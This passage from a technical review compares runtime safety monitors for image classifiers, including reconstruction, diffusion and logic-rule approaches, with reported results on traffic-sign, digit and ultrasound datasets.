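They showed how much the choice of scores matters with a simulated car that had to brake for a pedestrian stepping out between parked vehicles. The researchers ran the scene 53 times with disturbances such as smoke, rain and sun glare. The monitor stopped the car if the image lost contrast or if detected objects appeared implausibly from one frame to the next. They scored the same monitor in two ways:

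| What counts | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection errors in single frames | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught about three quarters of the errors and seldom interfered when measured frame by frame, but over whole runs it prevented half of the accidents and removed 80% of the driving time. The simulation ended a run as soon as the car braked, so a single false alarm could eliminate all the remaining frames.

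A false-alarm rate of 20% would be far worse in such a system. If alarms in successive frames were independent, the car would stop within ten frames about 90% of the time. Successive real frames are similar, so false alarms would tend to cluster and the car would usually get further, but not far enough to be useful. A practical system would have to wait for several alarms in a row or respond more gently than stopping the car.

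False alarms can also reduce safety directly. In another of the paper's examples, a drone in trouble picks a landing site from its camera image, and a monitor rejects sites that seem to contain roads or buildings. If the monitor rejects every candidate, the drone cuts its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. When Guerin and colleagues scored the monitor only on detecting bad sites, its safety gain was 0.805 and its residual hazard 0.195. When they scored the site where the drone came down, the safety gain was 0.108 and the residual hazard 0.212, because the monitor had sometimes rejected good sites when there was no safe alternative. The claim that false alarms matter less than misses therefore holds only if the system can respond safely to an alarm.

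### Setting a threshold before the threat is known

Most research on monitors avoids choosing a threshold by reporting a score such as the area under the ROC curve, which summarises the trade-off between errors caught and false alarms across all possible thresholds. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* that a high score shows that a good threshold exists, but not that an engineer could find it before knowing what kinds of input the monitor will receive.

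They tested this with 24 combinations of image collection, classifier and monitor. The monitor's task was to reject the classifier's wrong answers and accept its right ones. They tested each combination against nine threats, one at a time, including new classes, blurred or brightened images, and images altered by an attacker. They chose thresholds both with and without examples of the threat being tested.

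Thresholds worked best when the researchers tuned them on ordinary images and examples of the same threat. This is awkward for a monitor meant to catch unforeseen threats, because engineers who had such examples would normally add them to the classifier's training data. Adding examples of the eight other threats didn't make up for having none of the threat itself. When the threat was unknown, it worked better to use ordinary images alone and pick the threshold with the highest g-mean, the geometric mean of the share of errors caught and the share of correct answers accepted.

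The target used to set the thresholds also mattered. In early trials Dang and colleagues tuned the thresholds for the F1 score, and in 116 of 864 cases the resulting monitor rejected every test image. They also examined the common practice of setting the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95% of correct answers. This kept false alarms low but scored worse on both balanced measures, F1 and g-mean, than tuning for g-mean did.

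The 99th-percentile rule in the Clausthal baseline resembles that practice. Its advantage is that it uses no novel images, so it doesn't require knowledge of the threat. The semantic error also has a threshold, the classifier's minimum probability of 0.99, and the paper reports results for only that value. A lower minimum would probably prevent some false alarms but let some novel digits through.

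On known and withheld digits, the semantic error has a g-mean of 0.89, while pixel error, the older decision rule, has 0.92 with the same autoencoder. With 100 images in each group, this difference is too small to mean much. The g-mean gives equal weight to both kinds of mistake, and the argument for using the semantic error depends on giving misses extra weight.

### Three monitors on 79 datasets

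Broader tests from the same year also make the results with digits look less secure. Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021) tested three published monitors in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, using 79 datasets made from traffic signs and small photographs. The datasets covered new classes, noise, corrupted images, changed conditions such as snow or fog, and deliberate attacks. One monitor, ALOOC, flags an image when its reconstruction error is too high. Outside-the-box checks whether values in the classifier's hidden layers fall within the ranges seen in training, and ODIN checks an adjusted version of the classifier's confidence.

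The main score was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect monitor and 0 for one that does no better than guessing. In one test, German traffic signs were the known images and Belgian signs the novel ones. The last column gives the coefficient for the answers of the classifier and monitor together on familiar German signs, where the classifier alone scored 0.96:

| Monitor | False alarms | Misses | Coefficient | Classifier with monitor |
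|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALOOC | 50% | 49% | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| Outside-the-box | 61% | 11% | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| ODIN | 99% | 0% | 0.03 | 0.50 |

Ferreira and colleagues concluded that the monitors were no more accurate overall than a random one. On familiar images, the monitors made the system worse because they cancelled many correct answers. The reconstruction monitor was also slow, taking 0.22 seconds per image compared with 0.007 for the classifier.

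Part of this failure may come from the settings. The original papers on ALOOC and ODIN gave no usable threshold, so the benchmark needed its own. For ALOOC it used the average reconstruction error of each class in training, and a threshold at the average will flag roughly half of all familiar images. That explains the 50% false alarms, but not why the monitor flagged only 51% of the Belgian signs. At this threshold, reconstruction error hardly distinguished new signs from familiar ones.

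The results also varied sharply with the kind of threat. ALOOC scored 0.81 on German signs under heavy artificial snow and −0.28 under heavy fog, which is worse than guessing. The classifier was small, and the benchmark did not include the semantic error. Still, Belgian signs are similar to German ones in form but different in meaning, much as the withheld digits are to the known ones, and pixel error again missed many of the new classes. The same datasets could be used to test whether comparing the classifier's labels would have done better on those signs.

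This score also depends on the proportion of novel images. The semantic error has a coefficient of 0.82 when there are equal numbers of known and withheld digits. If withheld digits make up only 1% of the images and the error rates stay the same, the coefficient falls to 0.20.

### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

More recent work examines what a monitor should detect and whether its alarms come in time to help. Schotschneider and colleagues conclude from their 2025 survey that no single monitor covers every risk, and they recommend combining monitors of different kinds. Monitors that examine inputs catch obvious anomalies but are less reliable on subtle ones. Monitors that examine outputs are limited because classifiers tend to be confidently wrong about unfamiliar inputs. The Clausthal experiment showed both weaknesses, since pixel error missed the withheld digits and the classifier accepted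 the letters.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, separate three monitoring tasks that researchers often treat as one. In their example, a network finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft, and the tasks are to check whether conditions are within the limits the system was designed for, whether the image resembles the training data, and whether the network's answer is likely to be wrong. A network can handle some unfamiliar images correctly and fail on some familiar ones, so an image's novelty is at best a rough guide to whether the network's answer is wrong.

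Rausch and colleagues measured only novelty. This makes no difference for a withheld digit, because every answer the classifier can give is wrong. It might matter for the 20 images of known digits that the monitor flagged. If the classifier misread any of them, those alarms would count as successes in Dario and colleagues' third task. Rausch and colleagues don't report the classifier's answers for these images, but classifiers rarely misread MNIST digits, so most of the 20 were probably false alarms by either standard.

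Current monitors can still raise more false alarms in use than their thresholds were tuned to allow. *RESCUE* (2026) evaluates monitors for robots controlled by models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. One monitor, tuned for a false-alarm rate of 5%, had a rate of 26.5% in the evaluation, even though it was good at ranking failed runs as riskier than successful ones. The Clausthal experiment showed the same kind of discrepancy, with a rise from an expected 1% to 8%.

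*RESCUE* also measures when the alarm comes. In more than half of the runs where the comparison was possible, every monitor raised its alarm too late for the robot to recover. The last chance to recover often came early in the run, so a late alarm isn't always the monitor's fault. Stopping the robot after that point saves little except time. Tests on single images, such as those of the Clausthal monitor, cannot measure this delay.

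## Comparing predictions, features and labels after reconstruction

The Clausthal monitor compares only the classifier's top class before and after reconstruction. The classifier also produces a probability for every class and thousands of activations in its inner layers. Other monitors compare these probabilities or activations, or use the predicted label to guide the reconstruction.

### Class probabilities

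*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) compares the classifier's full list of class probabilities for an image with the list for its reconstruction. The aim is to detect adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. Because the alteration is small, the reconstruction error can be small too, but Meng and Chen observed that the two lists of probabilities could still differ a lot.

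They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let P be the probabilities for the input, Q those for the copy, and M their average, (P + Q)/2. Then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ Pᵢ ln(Pᵢ/Mᵢ) + ½ Σ Qᵢ ln(Qᵢ/Mᵢ)

Each sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of one list from the average. The result is 0 if the lists are identical and ln 2 (about 0.693) if they have no class in common.

Suppose a classifier with two classes gives the input probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and the copy (0.6, 0.4). The average is (0.75, 0.25), the two sums are 0.072 and 0.054, and the divergence is about 0.063. The first class is more probable both times, so comparing only the top classes shows no difference. The lists (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) have different top classes, but their divergence is only 0.0002. The divergence can therefore reveal a large loss of confidence when the top class stays the same, and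 it stays small when a near-tie flips. Unlike a comparison of top classes, it needs a threshold, which Meng and Chen set so that each detector of this kind rejected at most 1% of ordinary validation images.

The formula works badly when the classifier is almost certain of both images. If the top class leads by 20 points in the raw scores for the input and by 10 for the copy, softmax turns both leads into probabilities above 0.9999, and the divergence is about 0.000016. Meng and Chen therefore divided the raw scores by a number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. With T = 10, the leads shrink to 2 and 1, the top probabilities become 0.88 and 0.73, and the divergence rises to 0.018. Too high a temperature pushes all the probabilities together and hides the difference again. On CIFAR-10, Meng and Chen used two detectors, with temperatures of 10 and 40. The lower temperature worked better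 on attacks that made the classifier mildly confident in a wrong answer, and the higher one on attacks that made it very confident.

MagNet also included a detector based on pixel error, and it gave the classifier the autoencoder's copy instead of the original image. Against ten attacks on CIFAR-10, it rejected or correctly classified between 76.3% and 100% of the altered images. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 90.6% to 86.8%. For MNIST, pixel error and the substituted copy were enough, and Meng and Chen left the divergence out. None of these tests involved new classes, so they provide only indirect support for using the divergence to detect novelty.

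MagNet failed against attackers who took the defence into account, but researchers still use it as a baseline. In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) tested it against 13 attacks and measured how often it correctly told altered images from ordinary ones. Its accuracy ranged from 44.4% to 81.0% and was below 50% for seven attacks, while their own method scored between 85.7% and 98.0%.

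### When reconstruction error is a valid signal

Comparing probabilities helps only if the autoencoder changes unfamiliar inputs more than familiar ones. Zhou (2022), in *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, gives two conditions under which a large reconstruction error is a valid sign of novelty:

- The input's compressed code lies in the region occupied by the codes of familiar inputs.
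- The decoder, the half of the autoencoder that expands codes, can rebuild familiar inputs accurately from that region.

If both conditions hold, the decoder turns a novel input's code into something familiar, which differs from the input. If the code lies outside the region, the decoder may produce anything, including a perfect copy of the input. Zhou's example is an image whose pixels are all zero. An autoencoder without bias terms will output all zeros for this image, so its error is zero even if it has never trained on a blank image.

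An autoencoder can also accurately reconstruct inputs that are far from its training data. Suppose an autoencoder compresses two numbers into one and trains on pairs of equal numbers between 0 and 1. It can learn to store the first number and output it twice, in which case it will also reconstruct the pair (100, 100) perfectly. The odd mixtures of the digits 0 and 1 in Bouman and Heskes's *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* are a milder case of the same problem, since they came from codes that few real digits occupy.

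The two conditions conflict. A smaller code leaves less room for codes outside the familiar region, but it also makes familiar images harder to reconstruct, and poor reconstructions of familiar images cause false alarms.

In road images, a distant vehicle covers few pixels. Like the ten pixels that turn a 3 into an 8, those pixels may affect the MSE no more than a slight change in lighting does.

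*Comparing autoencoder-based approaches for anomaly detection in highway driving scenario images* (Mosin, Staron and colleagues, 2022) tested whether autoencoders could detect vehicles in front of a car. Earlier work with driving images had looked at changes that alter most of the picture, such as fog or a different landscape. The 2022 paper reports 27 experiments with five autoencoders and two sets of simulated images, using either the reconstruction error or the compressed code to detect the vehicles.

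The best autoencoders reached areas under the ROC curve of 0.976 and 0.993 on the two sets, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. They had skip connections, which carry detail past the narrow middle layer, so forcing all the information through that layer isn't always best. However, performance varied considerably between experiments, and the method depended strongly on colour, which limited where it could be used. Mosin and colleagues conclude that it needs testing on real images and other driving situations before anyone can apply it safely.

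### Rebuilding the classifier's features

Zhou's way around the conflict is to stop rebuilding the image. A classifier's second-to-last layer already summarises the image in a fairly short list of activations, called features, which leaves out much of the detail that is irrelevant to the class. The method, layerwise semantic reconstruction, works on this list:

1. The trained classifier computes the features of the input.
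2. A new layer converts them into one raw score per known class, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities.
3. One small decoder rebuilds the features from the raw scores, and another rebuilds the raw scores from the probabilities.
4. The monitor multiplies three values together. One reflects how high the largest probability is, and the other two reflect how small the reconstruction errors are, all relative to familiar validation images.

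The class probabilities act as a very small code, which helps meet the first condition. Each decoder has to restore only what a single step lost, which helps meet the second.

Raw reconstruction error can make unfamiliar images look familiar, because classifiers tend to produce weaker activations for them, and feature vectors with small values tend to have small reconstruction errors. Zhou therefore divides the error by the length (norm) of the original feature vector. For example, if a familiar image has features of length 10 and an error of 1, its normalised error is 0.1. If a novel image has features of length 2 and an error of 0.5, its raw error is lower, but its normalised error is higher, at 0.25.

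Zhou started from an earlier autoencoder method and changed one part at a time. In the test below, CIFAR-100 images were familiar and cropped images from TinyImageNet, another photograph collection, were novel. The middle column gives the share of novel images that the monitor missed with its threshold set to accept 95% of familiar ones:

| Version | Novel images missed | ROC area |
|---|---|---|
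| Rebuilds the image | 42.0% | 89.2% |
| Rebuilds features, ordinary error | 99.5% | 36.7% |
| Rebuilds features, normalised error | 5.9% | 98.6% |
| Adds the class-probability code | 3.0% | 99.1% |
| Adds layer-by-layer decoding | 1.5% | 99.4% |

Switching from pixels to features made the monitor far worse than guessing until Zhou also changed the distance function. Features are closer to meaning than pixels are, but the difference between two sets of features isn't necessarily a useful measure.

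With this classifier, a Wide-ResNet, the full method missed between 1.5% and 9.0% of novel images in five such tests. With a DenseNet, another standard design, it missed between 7.8% and 18.0%, and some rival methods did better. The monitor doesn't alter a finished classifier, but it needs one that is very confident about familiar images. To get one, Zhou trained without weight decay, a common penalty that keeps a network's weights small. This lowered the DenseNet's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77% to 72%, though the Wide-ResNet lost only about one point.

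The low miss rates also depend on the test images. The monitor missed 1.5% of TinyImageNet pictures when they were cropped to size and 6.6% when they were shrunk, so it must be reacting partly to how the images were prepared. A new kind of traffic sign, photographed by the same camera as the known ones, would not differ from them in this way.

Features can also come from a network other than the monitored classifier. Perceptual losses such as LPIPS and DISTS pass two images through a network trained on a large photograph collection and compare its activations at several layers, so they are less sensitive than MSE to small shifts and more sensitive to changes in shape and texture. Engineers use them both to train image-generating networks and to judge the results. They are less suited to a monitor because they measure general visual similarity, while a monitor has to detect whether the class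 has changed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Semantic Mismatch under Masking* (Yang, Gao and Xu, 2022) tested them with CIFAR-10 as the familiar images and CIFAR-100 as the novel ones. With 95% of familiar images again accepted, LPIPS alone missed 76.6% of the novel images and DISTS alone missed 82.0%, while the paper's own scorer, trained specifically to recognise mismatched classes, missed 42.8%.

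### Rebuilding the image from its predicted label

That scorer belongs to MoodCat, a monitor for classifiers. An ordinary autoencoder rebuilds an image from the image alone, but MoodCat's generator also receives the classifier's predicted label and is meant to produce an image of that class. If the classifier calls a car a stop sign, the generator produces something like a stop sign, which looks nothing like the car.

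MoodCat first hides a random 10% to 30% of the input so that the label can have more influence on the generated image. The scorer then compares the input with the generated image. The scorer is trained only on familiar images. For each one, the generator produces one image from the true label and another from a random wrong label, and the scorer learns to tell the matching pair from the mismatched one. The finished monitor uses the scorer together with two other measures, LPIPS and DISTS, and flags an input if any of the three exceeds its threshold.

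Yang and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as the familiar images and tested MoodCat on six collections of novel ones, after removing pictures of familiar classes such as cats and trucks from those collections. MoodCat's average ROC area was 91.4%, compared with 82.0% for ODIN and 83.8% for EBO, two methods that use only the classifier's outputs. MoodCat still missed 38.8% of the novel images on average. In another test, closer to the one with withheld digits, MoodCat trained on six CIFAR-10 classes and had to detect the other four. It scored 89.5%, compared with 83.5% for the best earlier method.

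The label accounts for most of this. On the test with CIFAR-100 as the novel images, removing the label from the generator cut the ROC area from 89.6% to 63.6%. In a separate comparison, training and running the monitor with masks raised the area only from 90.8% to 91.8%.

### Diffusion models

MoodCat's generator is hard to train on large collections because it must match both the image and the label, which may conflict. *DiffGuard* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) replaces the generator with a ready-made diffusion model, a network that has learned to turn noise into images by removing a little noise at a time. DiffGuard runs this process backwards to convert the input into a noisy code, then removes the noise again while steering the image towards the predicted label.

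The steering has to be based on what the monitored classifier has learned about each class. Diffusion models often come with a classifier trained on noisy images, but on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, it disagreed with the monitored classifier on nearly 35% of images. The monitored classifier, however, performs poorly on noisy images. Gao and colleagues therefore estimated the clean image at each step and gave the classifier that estimate with random patches cut out. Together, these two changes raised the average ROC area on ImageNet from 55.6%, little better than guessing, to 76.6%.

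DiffGuard's area was still below the 80.8% of KNN, a much simpler method that measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. The best results came from combining the two methods and using DiffGuard only where KNN's result was uncertain, which raised the area to 82.9% and lowered the share of novel images missed from 71.7% to 63.4%.

On CIFAR-10, steering the reconstruction towards the predicted label made almost no difference. DiffGuard, which uses this steering, had an average area of 90.9% on two collections of similar-looking novel images. DiffNB, which rebuilds the image with the same diffusion model but no steering, had 90.8%.

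Gao and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier labels a familiar image of a cat as a dog, DiffGuard generates a dog and raises a false alarm. To measure the effect, they replaced the classifier's predictions with the true labels for familiar images and random labels for novel ones. The area under the curve rose to 98.4%, and the share of novel images missed fell from 49.1% to 7.5%.

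Correct labels for familiar images may explain only part of the jump. A real classifier usually assigns a novel image to the class it most resembles, such as "car" for a van, and an image steered towards "car" may still look much like the van. An image steered towards a random label such as "frog" would obviously not match. The experiment therefore shows how well the method could work if mistakes were always obvious, and a more accurate classifier would probably achieve only part of the gain.

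False alarms caused by the classifier's mistakes are also useful in a safety monitor. A familiar cat labelled as a dog isn't novel, but the label is wrong. Monitors that rebuild the image without the label are likely to miss such errors, as with the badly written 7 that the classifier labels as a 1. A generator that follows the label would draw a 1, which could reveal the mistake. In the novelty tests, that alarm counts against the method because the 7 isn't novel.

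### Hearts in ultrasound images

The task becomes harder when familiar classes vary a lot and novel ones look similar to them, as in medical images. *Dual Conditioned Diffusion Models for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Mishra, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used fetal ultrasound videos, with five standard views of the heart as the familiar classes and images of the head, abdomen and thigh bone as the novel ones. The researchers trained the model on 5,000 heart images and tested it on 7,471 images, of which 3,162 showed other parts of the body.

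The diffusion model generates an image using both the heart view predicted by a classifier with 88% accuracy and a summary of the input's features. The monitor then computes the cosine similarity between the classifier's features for the input and for the generated image, and it treats the input as novel if the similarity is below 0.73.

ALOCC reconstructed hearts and other body parts equally faithfully, so its reconstructions did little to distinguish them, and its ROC area was 57.2%. A diffusion model without guidance always produced a heart, but often in a different view from the input, which made familiar images look novel. Its ROC area was 63.9%, compared with 77.6% for the model with two guides.

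Mishra and colleagues also tested the guides separately, with the same way of comparing images:

| Guidance | ROC area | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 68.2% |
| Predicted label | 75.3% | 74.4% |
| Image features | 77.4% | 77.0% |
| Both | 77.6% | 78.0% |

The label helped on its own but added little once the model had the image features. It contributed much less than it did in MoodCat, perhaps because all five classes are views of the same organ.

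Based on the reported precision and F1 score, the full model missed about 25% of the images of other body parts and wrongly flagged about 20% of the heart images. It was still the best of the methods tested.

### Requirements, running cost and blind spots

The monitors differ most in what they cost to run:

| What the monitor compares | What it needs besides the classifier | Extra work per image | What it tends to miss |
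|---|---|---|---|
| Top classes | Autoencoder | One reconstruction and one more classification | Novel inputs whose copy gets the same class |
| Class probabilities | Autoencoder, temperature and threshold | The same | Novel inputs whose copy gets similar probabilities |
| Classifier features (Zhou) | Access to an inner layer, two small decoders | A few small layers | Novel inputs with features like those of a known class |
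| Perceptual features | Autoencoder or generator, pretrained network | A reconstruction and two passes through that network | Small visible changes that alter the class |
| Input and label-guided image (MoodCat) | Generator and scorer trained on labelled images | About a third of the arithmetic of ResNet-50, a common classifier | Novel inputs that resemble the predicted class |
| Input and label-guided image (DiffGuard) | Diffusion model | About 2 to 20 seconds on one GPU | The same |

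DiffGuard's times come from a 2017 GPU, and newer hardware would shorten them. But a car travelling at 100 km/h covers more than 50 metres in two seconds, so the method is better suited to checking recorded images, or to rechecking the few that a faster monitor flags as uncertain.

Of the methods that use more than the top class, Zhou's takes the least computation, because it never rebuilds an image, but it also depends most on the classifier. If the classifier's features for a new traffic sign match those of a familiar sign, no decoder that works from those features can recover the difference. MoodCat and DiffGuard use the original pixels, so they can still reveal a detail that the classifier ignored, if the scorer or distance is sensitive to it.

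None of these studies includes the Clausthal monitor. Their miss rates can't be ranked against one another because they use different familiar and novel images. However, comparisons within the studies show that the choice of distance can matter more than the choice of features, and that the benefit of using the predicted label ranges from very large in MoodCat to negligible in DiffGuard's CIFAR-10 test.

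### Later work

Two papers from 2024 also combine diffusion with feature comparison. *Diffusion-based Layer-wise Semantic Reconstruction for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* uses a diffusion model for layer-by-layer reconstruction, and *Beyond Perceptual Distance* replaces the perceptual distances that DiffGuard used on ImageNet with comparisons of deep representations.

Other researchers use the diffusion model during training instead of in the running monitor. *Diffusion based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) starts with familiar images and uses diffusion to produce novel ones that are hard to tell apart from them. The method controls the parts that determine the class separately from the parts that don't, such as the background. A detector can then train on these artificial outliers. *GOOD*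 (2025) also generates artificial novel images, using an existing classifier to steer the diffusion model away from familiar ones. With this approach, the slow generation happens before deployment, and the monitor doesn't have to reconstruct every input. However, the artificial images may not resemble the novel inputs the system later receives.

The detector of Kaul and colleagues does not use reconstruction. It makes a second version of each image by rounding the pixel values to nearby prime numbers according to a secret pattern. It then finds the image's nearest neighbours twice, once by the classifier's features and once by the rounded pixels. One of its scores is again the Jensen–Shannon divergence, this time between the class labels of the two groups of neighbours. Its accuracy was 84–90% on three image collections against attackers who knew the design but not the secret pattern. Like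 MagNet, it is designed to detect deliberate alterations, and the tests did not include new classes.

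## Monitors that check outputs against known relations

A monitor can also work without a reconstruction, by checking whether a network's outputs fit known facts about the classes. For example, if a network classifies a sign as a stop sign and its colour as blue, at least one of those outputs is probably wrong.

### Semantic loss as an alarm score

The semantic loss needs no label, so a monitor could compute it for every prediction and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. *Gradient-based Inference for Networks with Output Constraints* (2017) also applies a label-free measure of rule violation to new inputs, but uses it to repair outputs. It adjusts the network's weights separately for each input to make the output follow the rules.

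Suppose a traffic-sign network has sigmoid outputs for "stop sign", "red" and "octagon", and the constraint is that every stop sign is a red octagon. With outputs of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, the constraint holds with probability 0.95, so the loss is 0.05. With outputs of 0.99, 0.05 and 0.90, the probability falls to 0.055 (1 − 0.99 × (1 − 0.05 × 0.90)), and the loss rises to 2.91.

A loss of 2.91 means that a random draw from the outputs would satisfy the constraint only about one time in 18. The score doesn't show which output is wrong, and it can also rise when the outputs are merely uncertain. With all three outputs at 0.5, for instance, the loss is 0.47.

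A monitor based on the exactly-one constraint would add little to a confidence threshold. For two classes with softmax outputs, the constraint's loss depends only on the larger probability, so it ranks images exactly as confidence does. A more useful monitor needs outputs for other properties, such as colour and shape, and rules that connect them to the class.

Even then, the monitor misses a confident error if all the outputs agree with it. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a test of traffic-sign recognition on in-car hardware, includes a likely example. The system confidently labelled an unfamiliar blue board with white text as a direction sign. The direction signs in its training data also had white text on blue rectangles, so correct outputs for colour and shape would have agreed with the wrong label. The monitor also misses reasoning shortcuts, because their outputs satisfy the rules while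 representing the wrong concepts.

Training with the semantic loss might also weaken it as an alarm, because the network could learn to give consistent outputs even for unfamiliar inputs. No published study appears to have tested the semantic loss itself as an alarm score. The closest evidence comes from monitors that check similar rules in other ways.

### Rule checks on traffic signs

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Logical Reasoning*, Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier (2024) trained three separate networks to recognise the class, colour and shape of German traffic signs. Their rules give the correct colour and shape for each of the 43 classes. Only 43 of the 1,720 possible combinations of answers obey the rules, and the monitor flags an image if the networks produce any other combination. This check uses only each network's top answer, whereas the semantic loss uses the probabilities.

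The novel images were unrelated to traffic signs and included close-ups of textures. The rule check alone had an ROC area of 86.1%, compared with 99.0% for the class network's confidence. For a yes-or-no test, the ROC area is the average of the share of novel images caught and the share of known images accepted, so the rule check must have caught at least 72% of the novel images.

The rules were more useful when added to another monitor. Averaging the confidence scores of all three networks gave an area of 99.77%. Also flagging every image that broke a rule raised it to 99.85%. With the threshold set to catch 95% of novel images, the rules reduced the false alarm rate from 0.99% to 0.60%.

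The rules catch a wrong label only when it conflicts with the other networks' predictions. The class network labelled one novel image as a priority road sign with 100% confidence, but the other networks predicted a red square. Priority road signs are yellow, so the monitor flagged the image. Another novel image got the label "keep left" with 96% confidence. The other networks predicted a blue circle, which matches that sign, so the image passed. An extra network trained to tell traffic signs from other images also accepted it.

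Rule checks can also make detection worse when the networks make many mistakes on familiar images. In a test with 16 kinds of primate, adding rules from a class hierarchy lowered the ROC area from 95.9% to 92.2%. The networks had misclassified nearly half of the familiar images that the rules rejected, compared with 18.6% of all familiar images, so some of the false alarms flagged real mistakes, as with DiffGuard.

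Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks*, replaced the strict check with a weighted one. A Markov logic network gives each rule a learned weight, and breaking a rule changes the alarm score by that weight. For example, a "stop sign" that wasn't octagonal raised the score by about 4.89, the weight of the stop-sign rule.

Weighting the rules made almost no difference on traffic signs, where the rules have few exceptions. It helped much more on photographs of faces, where rules about attributes such as age and grey hair often have exceptions. On faces, the strict check had an ROC area of 51.1%, about the same as guessing, while the weighted check had 84.1%. A method that measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images reached 95.1%, and adding the weighted rules raised that to 96.0%.

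When the class, colour and shape networks shared all their layers except the last, the ROC area of the weighted rules on traffic signs fell from 86.2% to 53.6%. Kirchheim and Ortmeier had expected a drop, because networks with shared layers tend to make related mistakes, so their wrong answers can agree with one another. This is the most important result for semantic loss, because in most of its uses all the outputs come from a single network. An alarm based on semantic loss would therefore probably work better with separately trained networks, although these need more memory and computation.

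### Semantic distance

In *Leveraging Semantic Embeddings for Safety-Critical Applications*, Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2019) check attributes without training a separate network for each one. They describe German traffic signs by five groups of attributes: shape, colour, whether the sign is crossed out, pictogram, and number. The groups have 49 possible values in total, and every sign has exactly one value from each group. A 60 km/h speed limit sign, for instance, is round, red and not crossed out, with a number as its pictogram and 60 as its number.

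Each class therefore has a prototype, a list of 49 numbers with five 1s and 44 zeros. To get a similar list for an image, the monitor multiplies the activations of the classifier's last hidden layer by a fixed matrix. The researchers calculate this matrix once, from the training images and the known attributes of their classes, so the classifier doesn't change.

The simplest check takes the highest value in each group and looks for a class with that combination. The classifier sometimes mistook "end of no overtaking" signs for "no overtaking" signs. In these cases, the predicted attributes were round, red, crossed out, cars and no number, which matches no German sign in the list. The colour also suggested a cause, since the images had red fringes from the camera lens that were mostly absent from the training images.

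Taking only the highest values discards information, so Brunner and colleagues also define a graded score, the *semantic distance*:

d = 1 − (s · c) / (‖s‖ ‖c‖)

Here s is the attribute list for the image, c is the prototype of the predicted class, s · c is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, and ‖s‖ and ‖c‖ are their lengths as vectors. The distance is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. If the attributes in the overtaking example were exactly 0 or 1, they would match the "no overtaking" prototype in four of five groups, giving a distance of 1 − 4/5 = 0.2.

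Brunner and colleagues tested semantic distance on 12,630 images of known signs. The classifier got 99.27% of them right, which left roughly 100 mistakes to detect. Semantic distance had a slightly smaller area under the ROC curve than Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network 100 times with random neurons switched off and measures how much the answers vary. But semantic distance needs only one run and a little extra arithmetic. It did slightly better than a method that compares each image's features with those of all the training images, although the researchers tested that method without first retraining the network, a step its designers recommend.

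With so few mistakes, small differences between methods are uncertain. The test also included no new classes, so it doesn't show whether semantic distance detects novelty. The attributes come from the same features as the classifier's answer, much like the shared layers that made Kirchheim and Ortmeier's rule checks ineffective. The graded score may be less affected by this, or misread signs may be easier to detect this way than unrelated images.

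Someone must also write the list of attributes. This is easy for traffic signs, which people designed to follow a system, but Brunner and colleagues note that it would be hard for handwritten digits or the mixed photographs of CIFAR-10.

### Naming the parent class of an unknown sign

With a class hierarchy, a system can report the broader class that a new object belongs to, rather than just "unknown". *Hierarchical Novelty Detection for Traffic Sign Recognition* (Ruiz and Serrat, 2022) gives the example of a network that has learned speed limit signs for 10, 20, 50, 90 and 120. When it sees a sign with a limit of 30, it should report a new kind of speed limit sign. A car could then slow down and request help, even though it can't read the number.

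Their network gives every class a prototype, including parent classes such as "speed limit". These prototypes are learned lists of numbers rather than lists of attributes, and the network compares each one with an image's features using the cosine of the angle θ between the two. Parent classes have no images of their own, so each pass through the training data relabels a random share of each class's images with its parent class.

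The *hierarchical cosine loss* is a weighted sum of four terms. The main one is cross-entropy applied to the cosines:

−ln( e^(s · cos θᵧ) / Σⱼ e^(s · cos θⱼ) )

where y is the correct class, the sum covers all classes j, and s is a scaling constant. The second term penalises an image whose features are closer to another class's prototype than to that of its own class. The third requires an image to be closer to the prototypes of related classes than to those of distant ones, so a speed limit sign should be closer to other speed limits than to direction signs. The fourth applies the same requirement to the prototypes themselves.

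After training, the network adds a fixed offset to the cosines of the parent classes and chooses the class with the highest result. Suppose an image has a cosine of 0.80 with "speed limit 20" and 0.78 with the parent "speed limit". An offset of 0.05 raises the parent to 0.83, so the network classifies the image as a new kind of speed limit sign. A larger offset detects more new signs but also mislabels more known signs as new.

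Ruiz and Serrat tested this on two large collections of signs photographed on real streets, TT100K and Mapillary's MTSD. They held out the rarest classes as novel, which gave 23 novel classes in TT100K and 39 in MTSD. The table gives the share of novel signs assigned to the correct parent when the offset lets the network classify 70% of familiar signs correctly. TD+LOO and Relabel are earlier methods:

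| Collection | TD+LOO | Relabel | Cosine cross-entropy only | All four terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TT100K | 12.6% | 48.7% | 83.9% | 83.7% |
| MTSD | 9.5% | 24.6% | 40.5% minus 2.9 points (37.6%) | 40.5% |

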